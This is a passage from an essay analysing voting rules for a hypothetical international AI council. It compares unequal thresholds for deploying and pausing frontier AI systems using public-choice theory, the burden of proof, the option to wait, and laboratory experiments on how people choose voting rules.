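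Even when the parties can bargain, the default determines who must pay. Suppose an AI system would bring its developer a profit of 100 and cause other people expected harm of 150. If the developer is free to deploy, the others must pay it at least 100 to hold back, and they would gain from paying any amount up to 150. If the developer needs their permission, it would have to pay them at least 150, which is more than its profit, so it doesn't deploy and nobody pays. The system stays off in both cases, but in the first the people at risk have to pay at least 100. If they can raise only 60, the developer deploys the system even though the expected harm exceeds the profit.

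In his published correspondence with Buchanan, *On Some Fundamental Issues in Political Economy* (Buchanan and Samuels 1975), Samuels complained that unanimity lets privileged people keep their advantages by withholding consent. Some of Buchanan's free-market opponents agreed. In a passage reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard called the unanimity rule a "fallacious support for the status quo", whatever that was.

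Buchanan denied that he was defending existing arrangements. He told Samuels that he discussed only changes that people agreed to, because neither of them had any right to impose his values on everyone else. In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he argued that the status quo is special only because it exists. Any reform has to begin from it or, as he put it, "We start from here". He thought that almost everyone, himself included, would prefer something different.

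The same chapter explains how people with an advantage might agree to give some of it up. In its example, two people live without law, and after the costs of fighting and theft, one has 10 units of goods and the other has 2. They make peace, which raises their holdings to 15 and 7. Years later, the richer one suspects that their strengths have evened out and that renewed fighting would leave each with 6. Since the poorer one now has less to fear from breaking the agreement, the richer one might accept a new division of 13 and 9 to make the agreement secure.

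A country with a lead in AI could reason the same way. If it expected a rival to catch up within two years, it might accept limits now that it would have rejected when its lead looked permanent. But the poorer party in Buchanan's example gets a better deal by becoming more dangerous to the richer one, not by having a stronger claim. A country that could neither build advanced AI nor threaten anyone who did would gain nothing this way, even if an AI failure would harm its people as much as anyone else's.

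Munger and Vanberg defend Buchanan differently. They argue that critics who say his approach privileges the status quo conflate the complaint about unequal options with the complaint about unequal people. They accept that the challenge is serious, but they ask critics for a "measuring stick", a standard independent of people's agreement for judging whether the status quo and changes to it are legitimate. Buchanan relied on agreement because he doubted that anyone could supply such a standard.

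The demand is fair, and it weakens the habit of treating a majority's wishes as legitimate merely because more people hold them. Critics also cannot assume that majorities reliably help the badly off. In *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*, Tullock (1975) contends that modern welfare states move income mostly within the middle class, and only modestly from rich to poor. If he is right, removing a veto that protects the rich may mainly benefit the middle class.

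But critics can judge a rule by how many people it disappoints, as Rae did, or by how badly off it could leave somebody, as McGann did. Not everyone accepts these standards, but Buchanan can't rule them out on that ground, because his own standard of agreement isn't universally accepted either. Samuels pointed out that agreement was only one of several values an economist might choose. Munger and Vanberg note that one can read Buchanan less strictly, as holding that unanimous consent is enough to make a change legitimate but isn't always necessary. On that reading, he and his critics could both accept some changes that a minority opposes.

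This exchange leaves Barry's and Rae's arguments largely intact. Reform has to start from the status quo, so negotiators must deal with the people who benefit from it, but that does not explain why those people should be able to stop reform altogether. The complaint about unequal people still holds only if the same people keep taking the same side, and whether they would on an AI council depends on who stands to gain from a pause.

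### Who gains from a pause

The design of the pause matters here as much as the voting rule. Suppose the leading developer has trained a system with 10^27 operations and its closest rival has used 10^26. If a treaty stops all frontier training, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in computation for as long as the pause lasts. If the treaty instead caps training at 10^27 operations, the rival can catch up during the pause. The leader might therefore support the first kind of pause and resist the second, even if its view of the danger is the same in both cases.

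Suppose two of the eleven council members are home to leading developers, three are home to close rivals, and six have no frontier developers. Four votes are enough to keep a pause in force. If the pause were a complete halt, the two leading countries could preserve their lead by prolonging it with two votes from the six countries without frontier developers. If it were a cap, the three close rivals could prolong it with one extra vote until they had caught up. Either group could do this without believing that further training was dangerous, although both would presumably claim to believe it.

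The charge against unanimity also applies to the council's own rule. Samuels worried that people with an advantage would keep it by withholding consent, and a country with a lead that a pause preserves could do the same with three allies. Drafters could weaken the motive by requiring countries that benefit from a halt to share access to their existing systems, or by ending the halt on a fixed date unless eight members renew it. Supporters of caution would dislike the second remedy because it would reverse the default and let four members end the pause.

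The people who would gain most from a pause may have no competitive interest in it. If advanced AI carries a risk of catastrophe, a pause that lowers the risk benefits everyone exposed to it, including people in countries with no AI companies and people who never use the technology. These people bear the risk without owning shares in the companies that would profit. Workers whose jobs AI might replace would also have more time to prepare.

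Under a pause, developers and their investors would forgo profits, chip makers would sell fewer chips, and companies planning to enter the market might be unable to. Bostrom emphasises that people who are old or seriously ill could die before a delayed system produced a treatment that would have saved them. It would be odd to say that pause supporters "already benefit" compared with these people, since a healthy person who avoids a catastrophe may be just as poor and powerless as a sick person who loses a treatment.

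Many people belong on both lists. A cancer patient is exposed to the same catastrophe as everyone else but has more to gain from a medical breakthrough. The conflict is therefore less fixed than the one between apple growers and cedar owners, and people's positions may change with each system. Companies and governments with large AI industries have more predictable interests. The strongest evidence that an unequal threshold was entrenching somebody would be a voting record in which the same governments blocked every resumption, or every pause, regardless of safety test results.

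Requiring broad consent for a pause can also protect those who already benefit. If switching off a running system took all eleven votes, its developer's home government could block the shutdown by itself to protect the company's revenue. If it took eight, that government would need three allies to block it. Users and businesses that had come to depend on the system would also oppose a shutdown. A rule that protected running systems would therefore give developers a reason to deploy before the council met, so that they would be defending the status quo.

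### One developer to deploy, every developer to pause

Without any agreement, the thresholds for deploying and pausing are more unequal than in any treaty proposed so far. Within the limits of national law, a developer with enough money and computing power can deploy a system whatever its competitors think, but a general pause requires every such developer to hold back. If eleven developers could each build such a system, deployment would in effect take one vote and a pause would take eleven. Rae called a threshold of one vote the rule of individual initiative.

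Suppose ten of the developers want a pause and one wants to deploy. A system runs. If every preference were reversed, so that ten wanted to deploy and one wanted a pause, a system would still run, so this arrangement fails neutrality just as the council's rule does. The gap between the thresholds for deploying and pausing is ten votes here and only two in the council. If each developer were equally likely to favour or oppose deployment, one that favoured it would always get its way, while one that opposed it would do so only about once in a thousand decisions.

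A critic could object that this isn't a voting rule at all, because each company decides about its own product, as a bakery decides what bread to sell. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar distinction in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They argue that letting any individual order the whole group to act would be far more harmful than leaving people to act privately, because property rights limit what private people can do to one another.

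The distinction works well for products whose effects stay with the people who make, buy or sell them. If an AI chatbot gives its users bad recipes, they can stop using it, and the developer who released it has not decided anything for the rest of the world. But the distinction fails for a system that could kill people who never used it. Property law cannot limit that harm in advance, and a court could not compensate the victims afterwards if the harm were large enough. A company that deploys such a system decides for everyone, and the ordinary defence of private choice does not justify letting it do so alone.

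The people at risk also cannot escape by moving. Munger and Vanberg note that unanimity, like other voting rules, is less worrying when people can easily move somewhere with different rules. Someone who dislikes a city's smoking ban can move to another city, but no country would offer protection from a global catastrophe. A government that leaves an AI treaty is freed from the treaty's limits, but its people remain exposed to other countries' AI systems.

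A treaty would not necessarily remove this imbalance. Rae observes that consensus can enforce itself where any member could destroy the benefits of cooperation by leaving, as in a cartel or an alliance between states of similar strength. A country that can build the most advanced systems could undermine a general pause in the same way. If six council members voted to pause its leading system and it refused, the other pausing countries might resume rather than fall behind. A small country without the necessary chips could leave without affecting the pause. Even with one vote per country, a pause could therefore depend on the consent of a few powerful governments, and be harder to achieve than the council's six-vote threshold makes it look.

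Deployment has an advantage because pausing is so hard, so some correction in a treaty's voting rules may be reasonable. But once a treaty can enforce its decisions, deployment loses that advantage wherever the treaty applies, and a rule designed to offset it would go on favouring a pause. If the treaty can't enforce its decisions, raising the voting threshold for deployment does little to restrain a country that ignores the vote.

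Someone who objects that unequal thresholds are not neutral should want six votes for deployment and six for a pause, with a council strong enough to carry out either decision. That is an argument for changing the council's rule and against leaving each developer to decide alone. Anyone who prefers no council needs a different argument. Buchanan's would be that no government should have to obey rules it has not accepted. Others might distrust international bodies, or hold that people should be free to build what they like until somebody proves it dangerous. Each is a reason to let deployment prevail when people disagree, and its supporters would have to defend that presumption, as supporters of the eight-vote rule have to defend theirs.

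## Arguments for giving one option the benefit of the doubt

Criminal courts openly favour acquittal, and few people object. The prosecution has to prove guilt, and if the jury remains in doubt, the accused goes free. Supporters of an easier pause can argue that an AI system should likewise stay off until somebody proves it safe.

### The burden of proof

A trial's bias towards acquittal is acceptable for several reasons. People can support the rule without knowing which side of it they will be on, since anyone might be wrongly arrested or fall victim to a criminal who escaped conviction. They also broadly agree about which mistake is worse. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio means a juror should convict only if she is more than about 91 per cent sure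 of guilt (L/(G + L), with L ten times G). Jurors also have no stake in the verdict, and it settles only one case.

Governments on an AI council would differ from jurors in most of these respects. Many could already guess their own votes. Some would also have a stake in the result, because their companies would profit from a deployment or fall behind because of it, whereas a judge would dismiss a juror who owned shares in the defendant's business.

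A bigger difficulty is that both sides can claim the presumption of innocence. A developer can argue that it is like the accused, because the council would be using the force of law against it, and that the council should therefore have to prove the system dangerous. Supporters of a pause can answer that the innocent people are those the system might harm, and that a wrong deployment would punish them without a trial. Both sides agree that hurting innocent people is the worse mistake, but they disagree about whether a wrong deployment or a wrong pause would do that. Courts don't face this dispute, because the only person they can imprison is the accused. Trials therefore show that a lopsided rule can be fair, but they don't show which way a rule for AI should lean.

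The two sides might still accept a voting threshold that depends on the evidence. Before considering any particular system, the council could choose a set of safety tests and an independent body to run them. Deploying a system that passed would take six votes, and deploying one that failed would take eight. Governments could agree to this rule if they didn't know whose systems would pass. They would still have to choose a threshold for systems with inconclusive results, and because AI tests are often inconclusive, much of the original disagreement would remain.

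### The value of waiting

The council can lift a mistaken pause, but a mistaken deployment could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo. If members expect to know more next year, they have a reason to pause now, because they can still deploy later, while deploying now may permanently rule out a pause.

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can vote on a project twice. If the project passes the first vote, it runs for two periods and nobody can cancel it. If it fails, the group votes again before the second period. In each period, every member has an even chance of benefiting. A member who benefits gains 1 minus the project's cost, c, and a member who doesn't loses c. At the first vote, members know whether they will benefit in the first period but not the second. They choose the voting threshold before learning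 anything about the project, when every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

If the first vote were final, a simple majority would be best, as in Rae's calculation. When a second vote is possible, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (about 64 per cent) and two thirds, apart from rounding. The table shows the formula's results for eleven members.

| Votes needed at either vote | Average benefit per member |
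|---|---|
| 6 | 0.177 |
| 7 | 0.199 |
| 8 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.189 |
| 11 | 0.188 |

The council's eight votes come out best, barely ahead of seven, and simple majority comes out worst, behind even unanimity.

This looks like strong support for the council's threshold, but the higher threshold helps by making waiting less attractive, not by making members more patient. Suppose the project costs 0.2. A member who doesn't benefit today would lose 0.2 now and could expect to gain 0.3 later, so adopting the project at once is worth 0.1 to her. Under a six-vote rule, the project has an even chance of passing the second vote, by which time she will know whether she benefits. Waiting is worth 0.21 to her, so she votes against a good project. Under an eight-vote rule, the project has an 11 per cent chance of passing later. Waiting is worth 0.06, so she votes to adopt it now. The low threshold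 also distorts votes on bad projects. Members who benefit today may support a project that will cost them more than it brings, because they expect it to pass later anyway.

The result doesn't depend on irreversibility either. Messner and Polborn also consider projects that the group can sometimes cancel in the second period, and the best threshold for larger groups is still between 7/11 and 3/4. In that version, cancelling a project takes as many votes as adopting it. The model therefore supports a rule requiring eight votes for any change, but it does not cover a rule like the council's, which makes stopping easier than starting.

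If the two votes can have different thresholds, it is best to set a low threshold for the first and a higher one for the second. With eleven members, that means six votes at the first meeting and at least seven at the next. A council that began with strict rules and relaxed them as it learned more would do the reverse. Messner and Polborn doubt that using different thresholds is usually practical, because people would dispute whether a proposal was new or an old one presented as new.

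Messner and Polborn say that the model suits groups whose members are unsure what they will want, and that the best threshold moves towards simple majority as members' interests become more stable. The model therefore gives little support to a high threshold on a council whose members can all predict their votes. It also assumes that members learn as much by waiting as by going ahead. Messner and Polborn contrast this with a model by the economist Strulovici, in which people learn only while the risky option is running. If the council could discover how a system behaves only by using it, a pause would produce little of the knowledge meant to justify it.

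The option to wait can also harm a group, because its members start voting strategically, though it never harms a person deciding alone. In this model, eleven members who had to decide once and for all by simple majority would gain 0.218 each on average, more than under any threshold in the table.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Supporters of a pause can reply that humanity would survive even a harmful delay but not extinction. That reply concerns the size of L relative to G, and someone who has already counted permanence in L can't count it again as a separate reason for a higher threshold.

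A pause may also be hard to lift. The political scientist Steffen Ganghof describes a similar problem in Germany in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?* (2012). He writes that all the parties in parliament wanted to reduce the veto power of the second chamber, which represents the states. But the states could also veto changes to the constitution, so far-reaching reform was impossible. If restarting a system took eight votes, four council members could keep it off even if the other seven were satisfied that the danger had passed. The argument from irreversibility depends on the council being able to lift a pause once it knows more, so it counts against requiring eight votes to restart a system, even if it supports requiring eight to launch one.

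### Consent and coercion

Another argument for favouring a pause is that nobody should impose a serious risk on people who have not accepted it. Rae's objection applies to the broadest version of this argument, since people who want a system can equally say that they never consented to live without it. In a narrower version, coercion in particular needs special justification. The philosopher Gerald Gaus used that idea to defend supermajorities, and Ganghof's article is a reply to him.

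Gaus holds that liberty is the norm, and that the state may coerce people only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A legislature can err by passing a law that some reasonable citizens regard as worse than no law, or by failing to pass one that everybody has reason to accept. Gaus thinks the first error is worse because it coerces people without justification, and he concludes that the voting rule should make laws hard to pass.

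Gaus's argument, applied directly to AI, supports the opposite of the council's rule. A ban on training is itself coercive, because governments would enforce it through inspections, penalties and the seizure of chips. If the council followed Gaus, it would need a supermajority to impose a pause, and the system would run if the vote failed.

Supporters of a pause can answer the objection from Gaus's own work. He accepts that once somebody shows that an action harms others, the burden of justification shifts to the person doing it. Ganghof observes that Gaus never applied this shift to voting rules, and works out what it would require. A legislature would first vote on whether an activity was harmful, with a bias against finding harm. If it found harm, it would vote on whether to regulate, with a bias in favour of regulation.

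Suppose the council needed eight votes to find that a system was harmful, and then eight to deploy it despite that finding. Seven members favour deployment, and the other four oppose it because they think the system is harmful. If all seven supporters call the system harmless, the finding gets only four votes and the system runs. If four of the seven admit that it is harmful but think the benefits justify it, the finding gets eight votes. Deployment then needs eight votes and gets seven, so the system stays off, although those four members could have had it deployed by lying about the harm. Ganghof raises this problem using the example of bank regulation, where legislators who feared excessive controls would have a reason to deny that risky banking practices were harmful.

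Ganghof accepts the presumption against coercion for the sake of argument. His main objection is that it does not justify a presumption against new laws, because people experience coercion when officials enforce a law, not when legislators vote for it. A law that cuts a tax rate from 80 to 20 per cent might greatly reduce coercion, but a supermajority rule would make the cut harder to pass and so protect the old rate.

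The same reasoning applies to a pause. A pause restricts developers for as long as it lasts, and the reasons that first justified it may stop holding. Under the council's rule, four members could prolong this restriction against the wishes of seven. If four members should be able to block coercion, they should be able to end a pause as well as prevent one. Ganghof describes a veto of this kind, which would let a minority of perhaps 35 per cent strike down old laws as well as new ones, though he doubts that it would be stable.

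Ganghof concludes that a legislature should normally use simple majority or another neutral rule. He argues that reasonable people disagree about what counts as coercion and when harm outweighs it, so nobody can conclusively justify giving one side an advantage. This last step is the most open to challenge, because it assumes that unequal political power needs a conclusive justification, a principle from Gaus's earlier work that Gaus seems to have dropped later. Ganghof also allows exceptions, such as for a group that is permanently in the minority. Small countries that bore the risks of AI and always lost the vote might qualify.

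The consent argument has some force even before anyone has proved harm. A man who points a revolver with one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. But a careful driver also exposes strangers to a risk of death, and hardly anyone thinks each of them should be able to veto the trip. The two cases differ mostly in the size of the risk and what people gain from it, and the council's members disagree about both in the case of AI. The four governments also would not necessarily speak for the people at risk, who may live in any of the eleven countries or in none of them.

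### A test for an unequal threshold

The weaknesses in these arguments suggest three conditions that a reason for an unequal threshold should meet:

1. Members could accept the reason before they knew which side they would be on.
2. The reason shows which option should need more votes, and roughly how many more.
3. The advantage ends when the reason for it no longer holds.

Blackstone's ratio meets the first condition in criminal trials and specifies how large the bias should be, but both sides of the AI dispute can invoke it. In Messner and Polborn's model, members choose the voting threshold before they know their own interests. The resulting threshold is close to the council's, but it protects the status quo, whether that is deployment or a pause. Gaus's presumption favours deployment until somebody shows harm and a pause afterwards, so it can't support a permanent bias either way.

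Some narrower reasons could justify favoring one option. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Members could agree beforehand that nobody can recall published weights, whereas the council can reverse a decision to withhold them at its next meeting. That would be a reason to favor withholding. If they also agreed that a wrong release would harm each opponent about twice as much as a right one would benefit each supporter, the formula would set the threshold for release at eight votes. This reason would no longer apply if somebody else published an equally capable model, because withholding this one would then protect nobody.

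The same reason would not justify requiring eight votes to restart a system that ran only on its developer's computers. If the council could reliably switch such a system off, its members could let it run for another month and still change their minds. A system that might copy itself onto other computers would be more like published weights.

Governments may give a good reason while acting out of self-interest, so the first condition needs checking against their behaviour. A country that trails in AI and argues for a high threshold on safety grounds should be willing to keep it after its companies take the lead. A treaty could test this by setting the threshold years before it takes effect, when members are less sure which of them will be ahead.

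### Ways to buy time without a higher threshold

A council that wants more caution could also keep a six-vote threshold for deployment and add a delay. This rule still treats the options unequally if deploying takes longer than pausing, but a majority that continues to support deployment eventually prevails.

Schwartzberg argues that good collective judgement needs deliberation and time, and that neither requires a supermajority. She calls a supermajority threshold a "blunt instrument" and prefers what she calls complex-majoritarian institutions, which help people think carefully before a majority decides. The council could, for example, hold two majority votes six months apart. If seven members favoured deployment at the first vote, the system would run after the second vote unless at least two of them changed their minds. Under the eight-vote rule, it would stay off until one of the four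 opponents changed their mind. The delay would give the four time to make their case, but would be wasteful if everyone already had the relevant evidence.

A minority could instead have the power to stop a system briefly. Legal scholar Adrian Vermeule subtitled his article on submajority rules "Forcing Accountability upon Majorities", which suggests that such rules can make a majority take a public position without letting the minority overrule it. In the council, four members might be able to pause a running system for thirty days, after which it would restart unless six members confirmed the pause. If seven members favoured deployment, the system would resume after the thirty days, but the seven would have to defend their decision after hearing the objections.

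This resembles the thirty-day emergency power in the drafted treaties, except that a group of governments would hold it instead of an official. It needs a limit, since the same four members could otherwise call a new pause every month. The treaty could allow only one pause for each system, or require new evidence for another. Requiring new evidence would be safer if a danger emerged late, but somebody would have to judge whether the evidence was new.

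If members can be absent, it also matters whether confirming a pause requires a majority of those who vote or a majority of all members, a distinction Vermeule (2005) draws in *Absolute Voting Rules*. Suppose four members of an eleven-member council vote to confirm a pause, three vote against and four stay away. The pause would continue under the first rule but end under the second, where staying away has the same effect as voting against. A government could therefore help end the pause without openly opposing it.

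An expiry date removes the need for a vote to end a pause. Suppose each pause lasted six months and took six votes to renew. If seven members favoured deployment and four opposed it, the renewal would fail and the system would restart. The unequal threshold could expire as well. The treaty might require eight votes for deployment during its first two years and six after that, unless six members voted to keep the higher number. Four opponents could then block seven supporters for at most two years.

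A date is only a rough guide to when a reason stops holding, and a deadline can itself decide the result. Schwartzberg describes two proposed amendments to the US Constitution. The Equal Rights Amendment failed when its deadline passed in 1982 with the support of 35 states, three fewer than it needed. An amendment about the pay of members of Congress had no deadline and succeeded in 1992, 203 years after Congress proposed it. A developer facing a six-month pause might therefore withhold safety information and wait for the pause to expire. To prevent this, the treaty could stop the clock until the developer handed the information over. Ganghof mentions giving every law an expiry date, but warns that passing them all again would greatly increase the work of legislating. A council with only a few pauses to review would have less to do.

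A delay can also apply automatically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but recommends a speed limit. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. This is meant to keep AI systems from building ever stronger successors faster than people can understand or control them. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

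If seven council members favoured deployment and four opposed it, the seven could approve the system at once, but its developer would have to wait before using it to help build a successor. Members might accept this rule without knowing whose model would come next, because it would apply to every developer. The power to extend the wait would need as much scrutiny as a voting threshold. The four opponents could not extend it if that took six votes, but if it took only four and extensions were unlimited, they could block that use of the system indefinitely.

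The wait would probably delay advanced AI by only a few months. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) that if the wait started in January 2027 and covered every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, research would continue with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly weaker.

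Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and recommends an early pause and an international agreement.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, says it may get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between what he recommends and what his company does to pressure from investors and competitors. A treaty would ease the competitive pressure because rivals would have to wait too.

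The table shows the outcome under each rule if seven members favoured deployment throughout and four opposed it. Six members can deploy a system under every rule except those with an eight-vote threshold.

| Rule | Result | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Eight votes to deploy | The system stays off | No limit |
| Eight votes to deploy for two years, then six | The system runs once the higher threshold expires | Two years |
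| Two majority votes, six months apart | The system runs after the second vote | Six months |
| A pause that expires unless six members renew it | The system restarts | Six months |
| A single pause that four members can start and six can confirm | The system restarts | Thirty days |
| A wait before the system helps build its successor | The system runs at once, with that use forbidden | 60 to 90 days, unless extended |

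None of these delays protects the four opponents from a majority that stays wrong. Delays work best when new evidence could change members' minds. A permanently higher threshold makes more sense when the two sides' stakes will remain different, but then the same governments are likely to lose every time, which is when an unequal rule is hardest to defend as fair.

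## What laboratory votes show

An unequal threshold is easier to defend if people would accept it before they knew which side they would be on. Economists can test this in a laboratory. They tell participants what they might gain or lose from a group decision and let them choose the voting rule, then reveal each person's stake and pay everyone according to how the group votes. In other experiments, researchers give one member a veto and record what happens to the money.

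### Choosing a rule before knowing one's side

In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment they ran with 130 people in Nuremberg. Groups of five decided whether to replace a status quo, which paid nothing, with a change that would pay some members and cost others money. Before learning their own payoff, each participant chose how many votes, from one to five, the change should need.

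*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an early draft by Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), includes instructions for a game in which five players vote on a change. Before rolling a die, they choose how many votes the change needs to pass. If it passes, each player who rolled a 1 or 2 loses €5 and everyone else gains €2. If three players gain, the change brings them €6 in total and costs the other two €10. If four gain, it brings them €8 and costs the fifth €5. The best threshold is therefore four votes, and even a selfish player should want it, since she may roll a 1 or 2 herself.

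Each participant chose a threshold for 21 lotteries of this kind. The computer then picked three of the lotteries, formed groups and gave each group the threshold that one randomly chosen member had proposed. Participants learned their own payoffs and then voted. They took home between €3 and €27, including the €15 they started with.

The table sorts the lotteries by their best threshold. The last three columns show a group's expected earnings from a vote if each member voted in her own interest.

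| Best threshold | Share who chose it | Average threshold chosen | Earnings with the best threshold | Earnings with the thresholds people chose | Earnings with simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.3 | €7.16 | €5.54 | €4.62 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.6 | €4.71 | €3.61 | €3.77 |
| 3 | 35% | 3.1 | €2.55 | €1.90 | €2.55 |
| 4 | 24% | 3.6 | €1.37 | €0.25 | €0.23 |
| 5 | 48% | 3.9 | €0.56 | −€0.93 | −€2.03 |

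When the stakes were unequal, people chose unequal thresholds, usually in the right direction. But they chose the best threshold only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Their choices would have earned 63 per cent of the possible money, against 59 per cent if every group had used simple majority. That small advantage came from the lotteries with the most unequal stakes.

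The lotteries whose best threshold was four votes most closely resemble the eleven-member council. In each, an opponent lost €4 on average and a supporter gained €1.50, a ratio of about 2.67, which is at the top of the range where eight of eleven votes is best. The thresholds participants chose for these lotteries earned almost exactly what simple majority would have earned. A third of participants demanded unanimity, which was too strict, and a fifth chose a threshold of one or two votes, which favoured supporters even though opponents had more at stake.

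Favouring the wrong side was the most expensive mistake, accounting for 16 per cent of choices but 59 per cent of lost earnings. A council that correctly saw which option needed more votes, but set the threshold one vote too high, would usually lose much less than one that favoured the wrong side.

The participants showed no special attachment to simple majority. They chose it 23 per cent of the time, and it was the best rule for 24 per cent of the lotteries. They did not clearly favour the status quo either. In a later version of the analysis, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2023) also found no significant bias in either direction. So neither side of the AI dispute can claim that people naturally prefer its rule, at least when they choose a rule to make money.

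People commonly set a higher threshold when members were more likely to lose, a mistake that would matter for AI. When a winner gained €2.50 and a loser lost €2.50, simple majority was best whatever the odds. But people chose a threshold of 2.4 votes on average when each member had a one-in-three chance of losing, and 3.7 when the chance was two in three. The adjustment is unnecessary because a change that hurts more people already attracts more votes against it. Someone who expects most AI systems to harm her country can vote against most of them, so her expectation doesn't justify a higher threshold as well.

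The 130 participants varied widely in ability. Sixty adjusted their choices to the stakes fairly closely, and one calculated the right answer for all 21 lotteries, while 24 belonged to groups whose choices tended to move in the opposite direction from the best ones. All knew the exact gains, losses and odds. Governments would also be arguing about those numbers, so they would probably find the right threshold less often.

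### Choosing a rule after learning one's side

Governments negotiating an AI treaty would already know a good deal about their own interests. *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms* (Engelmann and Grüner, 2017) tested what people do in that position. Groups of five in Mannheim proposed voting thresholds, this time after each member had learned their own payoff. In one version, each member had a one-in-five chance of gaining €14 from a change and otherwise lost €1. A single winner would gain more than four losers lost together, so one vote should have been enough to adopt the change.

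| Own payoff from the change | Proposed one vote | Proposed two to four votes | Proposed unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of €14 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Loss of €1 | 19% | 26% | 56% |

Most people proposed the rule that suited them. In the Nuremberg lotteries where a winner gained five times what a loser lost, only 11 per cent of choices were for unanimity. Among the Mannheim losers, the figure was 56 per cent, although the winners there had even more to gain. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and payoffs, but the gap is large.

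About a fifth of the losers nevertheless proposed the rule that was best for the group. That rule would cost them €1 whenever at least one of the other four was a winner, which happens 59 per cent of the time. Some people will accept a small loss to give others a much larger gain, which is encouraging, but a government's loss might be much larger because it could be giving up an industry.

In another version, a stake of just 10 cents changed people's choices. Gains and losses were equally likely and ranged from 10 cents to €7, so simple majority was best for the group, as Rae's calculation predicts. Participants with nothing at stake proposed simple majority about half the time. Those with 10 cents at stake did so 19 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent of their proposals were for the rule most favourable to themselves. With €7 at stake, 84 per cent of proposals were for the rule that most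 favoured the proposer.

Letting interested people choose the rule was expensive in that version. Groups earned about 35 per cent less than they would have under a fixed simple majority. In the version with gains of €14, members earned €1.30 on average, when selfish voting under simple majority would have brought €0.44. But a separate set of groups that actually voted under simple majority did better than selfish voters would have, because some losers voted for the change out of generosity. Compared with those groups, choosing the rule brought no statistically significant benefit. (A programming error gave some participants' proposals a better chance of being used, though Engelmann and Grüner found little sign that this affected what people proposed.)

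These results strengthen the case for setting an AI council's thresholds years in advance. They are also a reason to discount a government's arguments for a threshold that suits it. The fifth who chose against their own interest show that such a proposal isn't always selfish, but an outsider would struggle to tell which arguments were sincere.

Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, found that a group may fail to adopt a more efficient rule because its members must first agree to it. This obstacle was smaller when the less efficient alternative was risky. Similarly, the more dangerous a government thinks it would be to have no AI treaty, the more willing it might be to accept one with a threshold it dislikes.

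### Blocking a change for fear of the next one

Under a high threshold, members may also vote against a change they would like. Laing and Slotznick (1987), in *Viable Alternatives to the Status Quo*, studied a five-member committee in which any change needed four votes, so two members could block it. The committee decided six separate problems with different starting points.

An example with invented payoffs shows why a member might do this. Suppose a council of five has paused a system and needs four votes to change anything. Member E has no medical AI industry, so she would rather release the system to everyone than only to medical researchers.

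| Member | Pause continues | Release for medical use | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| B, C and D, each | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A, B, C and D all prefer medical release to the pause, and their four votes are enough to adopt it. But B, C, D and E would then have the four votes needed to move to full release, leaving A with 2 instead of 5. If A foresees this, she votes with E to keep the pause. B, C and D then get the outcome they like least, and A misses out on medical release, her first choice.

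McGann, who uses this pattern to argue against supermajority rules, reads the experiment as confirming that it occurs. Laing and Slotznick found that the status quo had important effects on the committee's decisions, whether or not a problem had a stable solution (an outcome that no group with enough votes would want to replace). Rae's calculation leaves out this effect because he treats each proposal as a separate yes-or-no question and assumes that members vote for what they want.

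The same fear could protect a running system. Members who wanted a modest safety restriction might vote against it if they expected it to lead to a ban.

Lowering the threshold to three votes would end the deadlock in the example, but B, C and D would go straight to full release. The council could instead require all five votes for full release and keep the threshold at four for medical release. A could then safely support medical release, because she could block full release herself. So a very high threshold for a drastic step can sometimes make a moderate step easier to take, if the members trust the council not to change the rule later.

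### What a veto earns

In the committees Laing and Slotznick studied, any two members could block a change. Giving a veto to one named member is different because the others always need that member's consent, while the veto holder can choose whose support to seek.

In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) had committees divide a sum of money. One member proposes a division and the others vote on it. If it fails, the sum shrinks and somebody makes another proposal. *Dissertation abstract*, a summary of Sung's doctoral work on this kind of game, gives the rate of shrinkage as 50 per cent for urgent committees and 5 per cent for the rest. Starting from $30, a failed proposal would leave $15 in an urgent committee and $28.50 in the others.

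Committees with a veto holder took longer to agree, so more of the money disappeared, and their agreements had less support. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto holders. Having a veto also made proposing the division considerably more valuable.

A veto could cause longer delays on an AI council than in the experiment. Everyone in the laboratory loses when talks drag on, which gives even a veto holder some reason to settle. On a council, a government loses nothing by prolonging talks if the default keeps the system in the state it wants, whether paused or running.

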